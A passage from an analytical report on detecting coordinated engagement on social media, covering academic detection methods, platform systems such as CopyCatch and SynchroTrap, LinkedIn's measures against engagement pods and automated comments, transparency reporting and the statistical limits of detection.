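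The researchers put two users in the same group only if both had liked exactly the same tweets and no others. Fifty groups had at least 50 members each, and together they contained 13,018 users, or 27 per cent of those studied. The researchers had also bought likes for their own test tweets, and the accounts that supplied them fell into separate groups, so the method can identify accounts that supply paid likes.

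It is much less clear what the other groups were. Their members had mostly liked just one tweet, occasionally two. The largest group was 3,217 people whose only recorded like was for the same tweet. A seller of likes could have produced that, but so could a good joke that attracted people who don't normally follow Danish politics.

Jahn and Rendsvig think the large groups are suspicious because they are unlikely to arise by chance. If any two users had a 95 per cent chance of matching without coordination, a group of 100 in which everyone matches one member would arise by chance only 0.6 per cent of the time, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 99 times is 0.006. But this calculation assumes that the matches are independent. It doesn't apply if thousands of casual visitors match each other because the same popular tweet drew them in. The researchers say that they can't infer coordination from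 correlation, and that the groups need closer inspection.

The strict test would also miss an ordinary pod. Twelve people who had liked the same thirty obscure posts would be much stronger evidence of an agreement than 3,217 people who had liked one famous post. But if each of the twelve had skipped a different one of those posts, or liked a different unrelated post, no two of their records would be identical. TF-IDF weights and a minimum number of likes would deal with both problems. Outsiders can no longer try this on X because the company made likes private in June 2024, and only a post's author can now see who liked it.

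### More actions and more platforms

TikTok is harder to study than Twitter because so much of the content is in the video. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) adapts the standard method by linking accounts that use the same sequence of hashtags, post at the same times, write similar text or link to the same sites. These signals suit centrally directed campaigns but would work less well for Călin Georgescu's volunteers in Romania, who were told to personalise their posts.

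Links to websites are easier to compare across platforms, since the same address works everywhere. Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, collected May and June 2024 posts about the US presidential election from 178,379 accounts on X, 15,537 Telegram channels and 6,137 Facebook pages and groups. They linked accounts that shared unusually similar sets of web addresses, and ran a second search within each platform for accounts that posted nearly the same text.

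The two searches together flagged 764 accounts on X, 233 channels on Telegram and 25 accounts on Facebook, about 0.4 per cent of accounts on X and Facebook and 1.5 per cent on Telegram. Most connections between platforms joined X accounts to Telegram channels, and much of what they shared came from strongly partisan or unreliable sites. Coordinated Telegram channels posted nearly half of all links to Russian state-affiliated media. The two searches found almost entirely different accounts. On X, only 0.5 per cent of the flagged accounts turned up in both, so searching only for shared links would have missed nearly all the accounts posting similar text.

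On Facebook, the text search flagged 16 accounts, all belonging to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network. The method correctly found accounts that worked together, but it labelled them inauthentic, and people who follow a media company's pages would hardly be surprised to see the same text on several of them. The engagement comparison has the same weakness. A typical post by a coordinated Facebook account got 317 reactions, comments and shares, compared with 89 for the others, but an established media company would probably get more than most pages without any coordination.

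The X results suggest that a group can be easy to detect from one kind of action but undetectable from another. Most studies still use only one kind, according to Mannocci and colleagues and *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025). The newer approach is to build a separate network, or layer, for each kind of action and look for groups across all the layers.

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, do this with reposts, hashtags, mentions and links. They also replace the fixed time window with gradual decay. Each time two accounts act on the same item, their link grows by

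e^(−β × time between the two actions) ÷ (number of accounts that acted on the item − 1)

The constant β sets how quickly the evidence fades. Suppose the evidence halves every ten minutes. If two accounts use a hashtag ten minutes apart and nobody else uses it, their link grows by 0.5. If they use it an hour apart, the link grows by only 0.016. If they use it ten minutes apart but 101 accounts used it in total, the link grows by 0.005. Because the evidence fades gradually, nobody has to choose a cutoff, such as 60 seconds, for what counts as suspicious. Each layer can also have its own β, because people may repost within minutes but reply hours later.

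Iannucci and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones on 26 information operations, and it had the best average rank of 20 methods on one measure of precision. A method that only counted shared reposts found none of the Iranian campaigns. Single-action networks like those of 2020 are therefore no longer the best tool, though they remain easier to understand and to check by hand. The test cases were all information operations, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is best at finding pods or fan clubs.

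### Repeated reposts on X

On X, a user can undo a repost and then repost the same post, which puts it back in followers' timelines. In *Attentional DoS* (September 2026), Toya, Sugano and colleagues searched 4.43 billion reposts made between April 2025 and March 2026 for users who did this repeatedly. The data covered only posts that X had classified as Japanese and that had received at least 1,000 reactions, so they leave out the small posts that most pods promote.

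Repeated reposting was rare, occurring in only 0.2 per cent of user-post pairs. Even so, nearly 900,000 posts had at least one account that reposted them three or more times. Just 8,685 accounts, which had each done this to 100 or more posts, were responsible for 88 per cent of the cases.

Toya and colleagues looked for organisation by checking whether the same habitual accounts kept turning up together, and analysed speed separately. They classed a post as organised if at least three habitual accounts had repeated it and these made up at least half of its repeaters. Only 9.5 per cent of the repeated posts met this test, but they attracted 83 per cent of the repeats. In more than half of these organised cases, they found no sign that accounts acted within the same minute more often than expected by chance, so a detector based only on bursts would have missed them.

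The number of accounts that repeatedly reposted a post was a poor guide to coordination. The post with the most such accounts was a convenience store chain's prize draw, which 18,874 accounts kept reposting over a week to enter. Hardly any of them regularly did this with other posts. They were presumably real people who each wanted to win, with no shared plan.

Most of the organised repeating was spam. About 98 per cent of it went to posts written only in Chinese characters, mainly advertisements for adult content and money-making schemes. The accounts often had names that followed a template and are unlikely to belong to real users. But 6,589 of the organised posts were about politics. Typically, about four habitual accounts repeated a Japanese political post a few times each. These small clusters look more like organised groups of real users, though nobody has checked who was behind them.

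The repeats don't seem to have won many new readers. Toya and colleagues matched posts that had early repeats with similar posts that had none, and followed both for a week. When the main repeater normally reached few people, the repeated posts reached a little over 40 per cent as many people as the others. When the repeater normally reached many people, the difference was small. The difference almost disappeared when they compared repeated posts with posts that similar accounts had reposted only once. People may repeat a post because it is failing, so these comparisons don't establish that repeating reduces a post's audience. But they cast doubt on large repost counts as a measure of reach, since the same few people can repost something many times.

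### Apps as a clue

Another possible trace is the software that people post from. Tweets used to carry a label naming the app that sent them, such as Twitter's own iPhone app or a scheduling tool. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (October 2026), Pote, Flammini and Menczer used these labels to study 43 information operations that Twitter had removed between 2018 and 2021. After they left out personal projects and widely used apps, their data covered 496 apps, 8,597 accounts and 21 million tweets.

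Some apps clearly had more than one client. A family of 48 apps, each named "erased" plus a number, appeared in 12 campaigns, from Serbia to Venezuela, and probably belonged to a service that anyone could rent. In another case, five apps used just 12 accounts, and the activity of four of the apps rose and fell at the same hours. They reposted both real newspapers and fake local news accounts.

The case closest to real users involved a set of simple web games called RoundYearFun. Players had complained that the games posted from their accounts and followed people without asking. When the researchers gave one of the games permission to use a test account, it followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four posts without notification. As in a collusion network, the players are real users with genuine accounts, but they have not agreed to these follows and likes. A list of who liked those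 posts would still make them look like members of a group.

Pote and colleagues also tested whether knowing which app an account used helps to find coordinated accounts. They started with five signals (hashtags, links, reposted users, reposted tweets and timing) and scored each account by how many signals connected it to the same other account. Over 26 campaigns, adding the app as a sixth signal raised the median AUC from 0.56 to 0.64, which is still not far above guessing. The app would help even less to find a pod whose members like posts through the official app, as millions of other people do. X has since removed the app labels, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test on current posts.

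### What outsiders can still see

The app labels were one of several things researchers lost. Almost every Twitter study described here depended on the company's API, which lets outside software request data. Twitter gave researchers generous free access to it until early 2023, when its new owner, Elon Musk, began charging. At first, the cheapest plan for reading posts cost $100 a month and covered 10,000 posts, whereas academics could previously retrieve 10 million a month.

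Checking each of the 13,243 tweets in the Danish likes study every five minutes for two days would take about 7.6 million look-ups. The $100 plan would have covered about 17 of them. Larger plans exist, but Pote and colleagues describe the API as extremely expensive for researchers. X also no longer provides the archives of removed operations that they used. Cinus and colleagues instead collected posts from X's website, which is slower and which X's terms forbid.

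Facebook's equivalent was CrowdTangle, a Meta-owned tool that tracked public pages, groups and verified profiles. Giglietto and colleagues used it for their Italian studies. CrowdTangle showed how many reactions a post had but not who had reacted, so it could not expose a pod of ordinary users. Meta closed it in August 2024, shortly before the US presidential election, which mainly hurt people who watched networks of pages, including many journalists.

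Meta's replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers more kinds of material, including comments. But only researchers at universities and non-profit bodies can apply for access, which excludes most newsrooms. Those who are approved must do most of their analysis inside a controlled system.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to data from the largest platforms. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests can ask a platform directly for public data. Those who pass a stricter vetting by a national regulator can also request non-public data. Most of the big platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator does the vetting for them.

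Access to public data has worked badly for researchers. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, including by banning eligible researchers from collecting public posts themselves.

The second route matters more for groups of real users, because it could let researchers see who liked what again. Researchers could not use it until 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Those rules mention users' engagement histories among the data that researchers might request. But a request must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as those to elections, and the platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets.

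Neither route covers a group's private messages, so researchers would still have to infer any agreement.

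## How platforms detect and respond

Platforms can't read an agreement that people make on another company's chat service, but they have far better records than outsiders have of how those people then act on the platform. They use these records to look for coordinated groups. When they find one, they have to decide how to respond, often without being sure that the group did anything wrong.

### What platforms can see

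Platforms record who liked a post and exactly when. They also log the devices and network addresses that people use, which can connect accounts that seem unrelated on the site. TikTok drew on these records when it told the Romanian authorities that it had found no technical traces connecting the devices behind Georgescu's support.

Impressions, the records of which posts the platform displayed to whom, help to put likes in proportion. Suppose two posts each get 40 likes in their first hour. If 2,000 people saw one of them, 2 per cent liked it, which is unremarkable. If only 50 people saw the other, 80 per cent did, and many of them may have come to the post in order to like it. (Or it may be a photograph of a new baby, seen mostly by relatives.)

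Even detailed records may not show whether users coordinated. Twenty colleagues in an office share a network address and may all like their company's announcement within ten minutes, whether or not their manager asked them to. Platforms also keep most of their current signals secret, so the best public descriptions of detection are about ten years old.

### Catching accounts in lockstep

In 2013 Facebook's main worry was spammers who sold likes for Pages. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) looked for lockstep behaviour, in which many users like the same Pages at around the same times. Facebook sets a minimum number of users, a minimum number of Pages and a maximum time window. The window can fall at a different time for each Page, so a group might like one Page on Monday morning and another on Thursday night. Users can skip a few of the Pages and still count as members of the group.

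*CopyCatch* starts with a few Pages and a guessed time for each. It finds the users who liked most of those Pages near those times. It then shifts the times to take in more users, swaps Pages that fit badly for ones that fit better, and repeats until the group stops growing. It needs only the list of who liked which Page and when, so it doesn't have to read anybody's posts. Facebook used it on a network of more than a billion users and billions of likes.

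The paper also calculates how much an attacker could gain while staying below the thresholds. In a small example, a detector flags any two accounts that like two of the same Pages at the same times. Seven accounts promoting seven Pages could normally deliver 49 likes, but they could deliver at most 21 without being detected, because any more would force two of the accounts to overlap on two Pages. Facebook's real thresholds were higher, but an attacker who knew them could still avoid detection only by delivering fewer likes. A patent, *Detection of lockstep behavior*, covers the same idea and mentions product reviews as well as likes.

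CopyCatch relied on each user being able to like a Page only once. Facebook's next system, SynchroTrap, dropped that requirement, so it could also compare repeatable actions, such as logging in, installing apps and uploading photos. It matched two actions if they involved the same thing, such as a Page or network address, at nearly the same time. To compare two accounts, it divided the number of matching actions by the total number of different actions the two had taken. It then grouped accounts that stayed similar over time. In one month on Facebook and Instagram, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns. Some of the accounts belonged to real people whose logins attackers had stolen.

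*In a World That Counts* (Yixuan Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a YouTube system that started from known spam accounts. It built a network of users who had engaged with the same videos at similar times, then searched outwards from the known spammers for accounts that behaved like them. It ran ten times faster than CopyCatch, and manual reviewers put its accuracy on YouTube comments at 98 per cent. Because the reviewers checked accounts the system had flagged, that figure does not measure how many spammers it missed.

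Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues point out in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* that a system trained on labelled attacks can't detect the kinds that nobody labelled. They modelled normal behaviour instead, such as how often people like things and which categories of Page they choose, and flagged accounts that departed from it. On Facebook data, this found fake, hijacked and colluding accounts without any labelled examples. But unusual behaviour can also have innocent causes, as when someone at home with a broken leg suddenly starts liking two hundred posts a day.

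### Real accounts that mix traded and genuine likes

Collusion networks were harder for these methods to detect because the accounts belonged to real people. On Facebook, members gave the network their access tokens, which are digital keys that let an app act on a user's behalf without their password. The network then used each member's account to like other members' posts.

Shehroze Farooqi and colleagues studied this trade in 2017. They joined 22 networks with decoy accounts, repeatedly asked for likes and recorded which accounts supplied them. The list came to more than a million. They then tested countermeasures with Facebook:

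- Cutting the number of actions that each token could perform had little effect, because the networks had plenty of other tokens to use.
- Cancelling the tokens reduced the likes, but members kept supplying new ones.
- Searching for synchronised accounts, as SynchroTrap does, failed.
- Restricting the network addresses that the services worked from was effective.

SynchroTrap scores two accounts by the share of their combined actions that match, which helps explain the third result. Suppose two members each give 200 likes in a month, 180 by their own choice and 20 for the network. Even if all 20 traded likes went to the same posts at the same moments, only 20 of the pair's 380 different actions would match, a similarity of 0.05. Two fake accounts that made only those 20 likes would score 1. In practice the real members matched even less because, as Weerasinghe and colleagues explain, the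 networks spread each account's likes over a long time and drew on a large pool of accounts for every post.

Sellers of fake likes could benefit from the same weakness. Researchers who studied these "like farms" on Facebook found that some made little effort to hide their bots. Other farms spread out their likes and also liked popular Pages, as ordinary users do, and Facebook's fraud detection worked poorly against them.

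*Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) examined five services whose customers handed over their Instagram passwords. The services disguised their activity as coming from Instagram's own phone app, which got around the limits on outside software. The researchers, who included Facebook staff, signed up decoy accounts that had no ordinary activity, so any like or follow had to come from the service. They used what they learned to identify every customer of each service, which required access to Instagram's internal data.

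Two of the five were collusion networks. One charged $10 for 2,000 likes on a post. For a one-time fee of $15, it would also stop using a customer's account to like other people's posts, so some members could receive likes from real users without giving any back. The other three services automatically liked and followed strangers in the hope that some would return the favour. DeKoven and colleagues call this "reciprocity abuse", a term that Weerasinghe and colleagues later applied to pods. Unlike pod members, strangers who return a like haven't agreed to trade, and they probably don't know that software sent the first one.

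The researchers then compared blocking an action immediately with letting it through and removing it a day later. Immediate blocking led the services to change their methods, while they mostly did not respond to delayed removal. A service can see at once that a like has been blocked and try other methods until one works, but it gets no such signal when a like disappears the next day. DeKoven and colleagues conclude that countermeasures last longest when they do not visibly damage the seller's business. At least three of the services had a lot to protect, since together they took in more than $1 million a month.

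### Why pods are harder to stop

Both studies dealt with services that ran software for many users, so there was a central service to act against. Manual pods have no central service, and Weerasinghe and colleagues add that methods for finding lockstep behaviour cannot easily detect pod engagement.

That is convincing for large pods but less so for small ones. In the Telegram pods where members had to engage with the five links before their own, the people who submitted links 10 and 11 would both engage with links 6 to 9. The next day they might be hours apart in the queue and have no posts in common. In a chat of twelve people who all like everything, any two members like the same ten posts out of every twelve (all except their own two). Over a month this creates a very strong pattern, which a platform that records the time of each like could find.

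To find groups that small, however, the platform would have to lower its thresholds, which would also flag many families, sports teams and close colleagues. It could narrow the search by checking whether people return each other's likes. That would rule out a singer's fans, who may all like her posts within minutes but don't get likes back from her. Friends do return likes, though, so the check would still flag the people the platform would least want to accuse.

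### LinkedIn's measures against pods

LinkedIn has talked about pods more openly than most platforms, and its measures since 2025 are the best current example of a platform trying to curb them. In July 2025 the trade publication Social Media Today, using data supplied by users, reported that pods seemed to be boosting thousands of LinkedIn posts a day. LinkedIn replied that it knew about the problem and that it reduced the reach of such activity when it found it.

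LinkedIn then added a sentence to its help page saying it may make comments less visible if it detects excessive commenting or the use of an automation tool. It could already limit how many comments someone made in a given period. Social Media Today noted a long-standing suspicion that LinkedIn was in no hurry to act because more activity makes the platform look better, and the company regularly announces record engagement.

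In November 2025 Gyanda Sachdeva, a LinkedIn vice-president, said the company aimed to make pods "entirely ineffective". It was finding more ways to detect them, flagging boosted posts internally and limiting those posts' reach. It would also act against browser extensions that comment on many posts at once. Social Media Today noted there was no evidence yet of what these measures had achieved.

LinkedIn defines a pod as a group of people, "often real members", who coordinate to trade likes and comments, according to a Forbes article excerpted in Briefly's *LinkedIn Just Killed Engagement Pods. Here's What To Do Instead*. The deciding factor is a "quid pro quo expectation", so asking a colleague to like a post is acceptable, but a group that expels people for missing their round of likes is not.

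This is more lenient than LinkedIn's written policy against advance agreements. The distinction is sensible, because most people occasionally ask a friend for support. But LinkedIn can't observe whether people expect support. It can observe only that they return favours, which friends also do. If a manager disapproves of anyone who ignores the company's posts, the team is obliged to engage but may not be trading favours.

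The evidence in the excerpt is that pods now carry a reach penalty, which falls well short of the headline's claim that LinkedIn has "killed" them. Even an effective penalty would leave the members' own likes in place. In the invented pod of 40 people, each post would keep its 40 likes and lose only the wider audience they were supposed to bring. That would defeat the purpose for members who want strangers to see their posts, but a member who shows her like counts to clients might still find the pod worth the trouble. ContentIn's *What Is an Engagement Pod on LinkedIn?*, a vendor's guide, says that pods run by hand are the most common kind and the hardest for LinkedIn to prove.

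### When a real member lets software comment

Some LinkedIn members now use AI tools to comment for them, partly because comments are good publicity for the commenter and partly because the ranking system uses the number of comments as a sign of a post's popularity. LinkedIn's terms already banned these tools, but according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, members kept using them.

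These members are real users, since each acts through her own account. But if a browser extension picks the post, writes the comment and publishes it while she is away, she does no more than the Reddit users who lent their accounts to LibertyBot. Many members fall somewhere between this and typing every comment themselves. One asks a language model to correct her English, another has it write a draft that she rewrites, and another approves fifty drafts in five minutes without reading the posts. All of their accounts would pass any test of whether they belong to a real person.

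The line therefore must depend on how much the person contributes to each comment. In early 2026 Sachdeva defined automated comments as those that a script or browser plug-in posts "without any human oversight or review". LinkedIn would remove them from the "Most Relevant" list that readers see by default, and might show them only to the commenter's own network, according to Social Media Today. It could also restrict the accounts of people who kept posting them. Under that definition, a member who clicks "approve" fifty times has reviewed her comments. PYMNTS's *LinkedIn Is Done Hosting Content Nobody Wrote* quotes a post in which LinkedIn executive Laura Lorenzetti allowed people to write with AI as long as the result represented their own voice and perspective. The member would probably fail that test.

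To apply this on a large scale, LinkedIn had editors label thousands of posts as generic or original, usually with several people judging each one, and trained models on the labels. Entrepreneur reports that LinkedIn's classifiers for comments look at wording, the number of comments someone posts and the pattern of posting, because a person using a tool may comment much faster than anyone could by hand. Wording is weaker evidence of automation than speed and volume, because people wrote empty comments long before they had software to do it. For example, people wrote most of the generic praise that gave away Instagram's pods in 2020.

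In July 2026 LinkedIn added a button that lets readers report posts that seem like "AI slop", which it defines as generic or repetitive posts that add no real insight. More than a million people used the button in under three weeks, according to *LinkedIn exec offers insight into the battle against AI slop* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the same total. The company also withdrew its own "enhance your post" tool, which had presumably contributed to the problem. Reports from readers are useful training data, but an organised group could coordinate them as easily as it coordinates likes.

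When LinkedIn launched the button, its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said the company was blocking hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day and had prevented "billions of other automation attempts" in the previous couple of months. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, attributes the billions to comments, but Srinivasan counted them separately. Even 900,000 blocked comments a day would total only 54 million in two months. Both figures count attempts, not people, so one script that tries a thousand times adds a thousand to the total. Neither measures how many automated comments got through.

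LinkedIn's most recent measure, in November 2026, targets comments that seem AI-written. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* that new classifiers assess how relevant a comment is and rank suspected AI comments lower without deleting them. LinkedIn also changed its notifications so that authors hear only about comments they are likely to care about. The notification change may matter more than it seems, because automated engagement often relies on people noticing it and returning the favour, and an author who is never notified is less likely to do so.

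Srinivasan said that tests had reduced views of "slop comments" by more than 20 per cent, and that everyone would get the changes soon. LinkedIn presumably used its own classifiers to identify slop, in which case the figure leaves out comments that the classifiers missed. These probably include specific, relevant comments that pod members generate with a language model. The measure also isn't aimed at pods as such, because it would demote AI-generated comments from people outside pods but not comments that pod members write themselves.

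LinkedIn has disclosed little about how often it penalises innocent members by mistake. The Next Web reported that LinkedIn claimed 94 per cent accuracy in early tests of its system for detecting generic posts, but gave no data on false positives. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, so the figure means little unless we know how common generic posts were in the test. If they made up 5 per cent of the posts, a program that never flagged anything would be 95 per cent accurate. If the false positive rate were 6 per cent, LinkedIn would wrongly suppress 60,000 of every million ordinary posts. People writing in a second language seem especially at risk, because they have good reason to use AI and may prefer safe, formal phrases.

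### What each response costs an innocent user

Nobody can be certain which groups have agreed to coordinate, so a platform should choose its response based partly on what would happen if it were wrong about a group. The consequences of a mistake vary greatly from one response to another.

| Response | Example | Cost to someone wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Discount votes | YouTube leaves out traffic that it considers artificial | Her likes no longer help a post, and she probably never finds out |
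| Limit reach | LinkedIn may show a post only to the author's direct contacts | She loses readers, and perhaps customers, without knowing why |
| Add friction | LinkedIn limits comments in a given period | She has to wait before commenting again |
| Warn | LinkedIn puts a notice in an author's post statistics | Annoyance, but also a chance to change or object |
| Remove groups | Facebook removed ten pods in 2018 | She loses the group and the contacts she made there |
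| Sue sellers | Facebook sued a New Zealand seller of Instagram likes in 2019 | Usually nothing |

Discounting traded likes is the fairest way to deal with them. It corrects the ranking that the group distorted, and everyone keeps their account and audience. It also leaves little opportunity for sabotage. If a platform punishes posts that receive suspicious likes, somebody can sink a rival's post by buying likes for it, which would not work if the platform only ignored those likes.

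A platform can discount coordinated shares without ignoring them entirely. If five hundred union members share a post about their pay, their shares give the ranking system some information, though less than shares from five hundred strangers would. Counting them as fifty shares, for example, would be more reasonable than counting all five hundred or none. No published research establishes the right number, and the platform would find any choice hard to justify to the union.

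Limiting a post's reach is cruder, because it penalises the author, who may not have asked for the likes. It can also cost authors income if they find work through LinkedIn. Friction, such as a daily limit on comments, is easy to add and applies to everyone equally, but a limit high enough for a busy recruiter will also fail to stop most pod members, who need only a few dozen comments a day.

Removing groups does more harm to innocent people, since some members will have joined for advice or company. Facebook's removals also seem to have helped drive pods to Telegram, where Facebook can't remove them. Lawsuits avoid most of these problems because they target a business, but that also means they can't be used against an informal chat among twelve people, which has no seller to sue. Social Media Today suggests that LinkedIn, which has sued other companies over practices such as data scraping,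 could also sue those that run pod tools.

Platforms also have to decide whether to tell users about a penalty. In the Instagram experiments, quiet countermeasures worked for longer than visible ones, which is a reason not to tell people that their likes no longer count. But people can't appeal against a penalty they don't know about. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for demoting a post, except when it is "deceptive high-volume commercial content". That exception may cover a seller's bulk comments, but it should not cover a group of campaigners. It is less clear that a platform has to explain ignoring a like.

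LinkedIn has become somewhat more open. *LinkedIn gagne une première bataille contre les contenus générés par IA* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that the platform now notifies authors in their post statistics when readers have flagged their posts as AI slop. Honest authors can respond by writing better posts, but dishonest ones also learn which posts got past readers, although this helps them much less than instant feedback on every blocked action would. Warnings therefore seem a good first step for real users, most of whom have a reputation to protect, but a poor one for sellers.

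### What transparency reports count

Companies publish regular totals of what they remove, but these are of limited use for judging how they handle organised groups of real users. LinkedIn's Community Report, for example, counts fake accounts. ContentIn quotes its figure that LinkedIn caught 99.5 per cent of them proactively, before any user complained, in the first half of 2025. This percentage covers only the fake accounts that LinkedIn caught. If it stopped 995 before anyone complained and another five after complaints, the figure would be 99.5 per cent, even if 10,000 more remained on the site. Pod members would not be counted, because their accounts are genuine.

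Reports under the Digital Services Act cover a wider range of action. *LinkedIn increases push against inauthentic activity* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a significant jump in LinkedIn's enforcement against inauthentic activity in the EU in the first half of 2026. LinkedIn's active users there grew only from about 55.1 million to 56.5 million, too little to explain the jump. The total number of enforcement actions doesn't show whether the company faced more manipulation, became better at finding it or began to count more kinds of it.

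The Act also requires platforms to report on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. This should help innocent users, but an error rate averaged over all moderation would mostly reflect ordinary spam and fake accounts, which are easier to judge than a circle of friends. To assess action against pods, outsiders would need to know how many groups of genuine accounts a platform has flagged, how many of their votes it has discounted, how much reach their posts have lost and how many appeals have succeeded. A company that discounts votes quietly has an understandable reason not to publish all of this, but it could give totals without revealing how it found the groups.

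### Tests that buy engagement

Researchers can buy likes for decoy posts and watch what happens, which lets them check a platform's enforcement without relying on its own figures. The survey *Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media* (2020) describes an early test in which Emiliano De Cristofaro and colleagues set up decoy Facebook pages, obtained likes from like farms and Facebook advertisements, and checked for new likes every two hours. A decoy page has no real audience, so its likes come almost entirely from the source under test.

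NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia, has run a larger version of this test repeatedly over several years. In 2019, it bought about 54,000 comments, likes, views and followers on four platforms for 300 euros, and roughly four in five were still online about four weeks later. The centre also reported a sample of the accounts to the platforms, and 95 per cent were still active three weeks later.

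By the autumn 2025 test, the average price of an engagement had fallen from about 0.55 cents to 0.25 cents, though the mix of platforms and products had also changed, and views cost much less than comments. Most platforms were still slow to remove the fake accounts, but VKontakte's far better record suggests they could have done much more.

These tests measure how well platforms remove fake accounts, which should be easier than finding real people who trade likes by hand. A platform that leaves most purchased accounts active for a month is unlikely to be good at the harder task, though it might be if it focuses on discounting likes rather than closing accounts. A purchased like can stay visible without affecting the ranking, and a researcher who checks only whether it is still there would record a failure.

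No comparable test of a pod appears to exist. Researchers could submit decoy posts to a pod and measure how many people outside it saw them. But to stay in the pod, they would have to keep liking other members' posts, which would mislead the same readers and advertisers that the pod misleads.

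## How far detection can be trusted

There is no decoy test of pods, so the best public figures on detecting them still come from the classifier that Weerasinghe and colleagues published in 2020. It caught 87 per cent of posts from pods that traded likes and comments, and wrongly flagged 14 per cent of ordinary posts. The share of flagged posts that actually come from pods depends on how common such posts are.

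### Most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 posts went through a pod.

| | Podded | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 87 | 1,386 | 1,473 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 8,514 | 8,527 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Nobody knows what share of Instagram posts are podded. If it is 1 per cent, only 87 of the 1,473 flags are correct, a precision of about 6 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, precision is 41 per cent. Precision was 87 per cent in the paper's own test because podded and ordinary posts seem to have been about equally common there. For half the flags to be correct when 1 per cent of posts are podded, the false positive rate would have to fall from 14 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

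The error rate on everyday posts may also differ from 14 per cent. The researchers chose ordinary posts with about as much engagement as the podded ones, which made the test harder. Most people's photographs get few comments, and a low count makes the classifier less likely to flag a post. If it wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of everyday posts, precision would rise to 31 per cent. But a wedding photograph can attract forty comments that say "beautiful" or "love this", and the classifier associates such generic praise with pods. Some of the "ordinary" accounts may also have belonged to pods that the researchers didn't know about, in which case some of the apparent false alarms were correct.

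A platform could wait until it had flagged many posts by the same person before acting. If the detector's errors were independent, only about one innocent user in 7,000 would have ten or more of her last 20 posts flagged. But the errors wouldn't be independent, because the same friends write the same sort of comment each time. Waiting would also miss people who use pods only occasionally.

### Labels from accounts that Twitter removed

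The pod classifier was at least trained on posts that people had submitted to pods. Most research on coordination relies instead on the archive of information operations that Twitter used to publish. According to *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), Twitter released more than 141 datasets from 21 countries. They cover accounts that it had suspended for manipulation, with tactics such as multiple accounts, fake accounts and automation.

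Researchers also need innocent accounts for comparison. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) provides these for 26 campaigns. It includes more than 13 million posts by 303,000 accounts that discussed similar topics at the same time as the campaigns. Most of the tests described below use all or part of this collection.

The benchmark built from Twitter's archive is useful for testing detection of state operations but poor for testing detection of pods of real users. Twitter was looking for fake and automated accounts, so a pod of forty real people with one account each would rarely have ended up in the archive. The labels also favour methods that find what Twitter could already catch. If a new detector found a better-hidden operation among the comparison accounts, the researchers would count all its accounts as false alarms.

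Even the positive labels are uncertain. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) says that nobody can be sure of the origins and intentions of the archived accounts, and that Twitter acknowledged this. The labels also don't identify which accounts within a campaign worked together.

Toya and colleagues mention studies that took labels from other sources, including accounts of known identity, bots researchers had bought on a black market, and campaigns whose participants posted in sync and then immediately deleted their posts. Immediate deletion is a good sign of coordination, since a fan has little reason to delete a tribute to a singer a minute after posting it, but it identifies only groups that delete their posts. For real users, the best labels are the groups' own records, such as India's tweet banks, but most of these come from groups that were open to strangers.

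### What counts as chance

A researcher needs a null model to judge whether two accounts are suspiciously similar. The model describes how similar they would be without coordinating. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tried four null models on the 26 campaigns.

They took pairs of accounts that had acted on the same thing, such as a post both had reposted, and measured the average gap between one account's action and the other's next one. They then redrew the times at random 100 times and counted how often the random gap was at least as short as the real one. If this happened four times, the p-value was (4 + 1) ÷ (100 + 1), or about 0.05. A small p-value means that such a short gap would rarely occur by chance under the null model. Finally, they combined the pair's p-values for everything both accounts had acted on.

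| Null model | How it redraws the times | Innocent pattern it allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform by action | Evenly over the period in which anyone took that kind of action | Hardly any |
| Uniform by account | Evenly over each account's own active period | Some accounts are active for only part of the time |
| Account activity | On the same date, at hours when the account is usually active | Daily habits |
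| Item virality | From the times when all accounts acted on the same item | A rush to something popular |

Two office workers who both repost during lunch look suspicious under the uniform models but not under the account-activity model. Two fans who repost a singer's announcement within a minute of its release look suspicious under every model except item virality. None of the four models accounts for both users' habits and a post's popularity, and the researchers warn that a model that did might also fail to flag real coordination.

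### How small a group can hide

Iannucci and colleagues then asked how strong a group's coordination must be to be detectable. They turned each p-value into a score, −ln(p) − 1, which averages 0 for pairs that act independently. A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of about 2.

The scores for all pairs of n accounts can be arranged in a square table with a row and a column for each account. If k of the accounts coordinate and are listed first, their scores form a k-by-k block of higher values in the corner. In practice the accounts are in no useful order, so the block is scattered across the table. Statisticians call finding it the planted submatrix problem, and they have worked out much of when it can be solved.

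The signal strength, μ (mu), is the average score of the pairs inside the group. No test is reliable if μ is below the smaller of

√(2 ln(n/k) ÷ (k − 1)) and √2 × n ÷ k²

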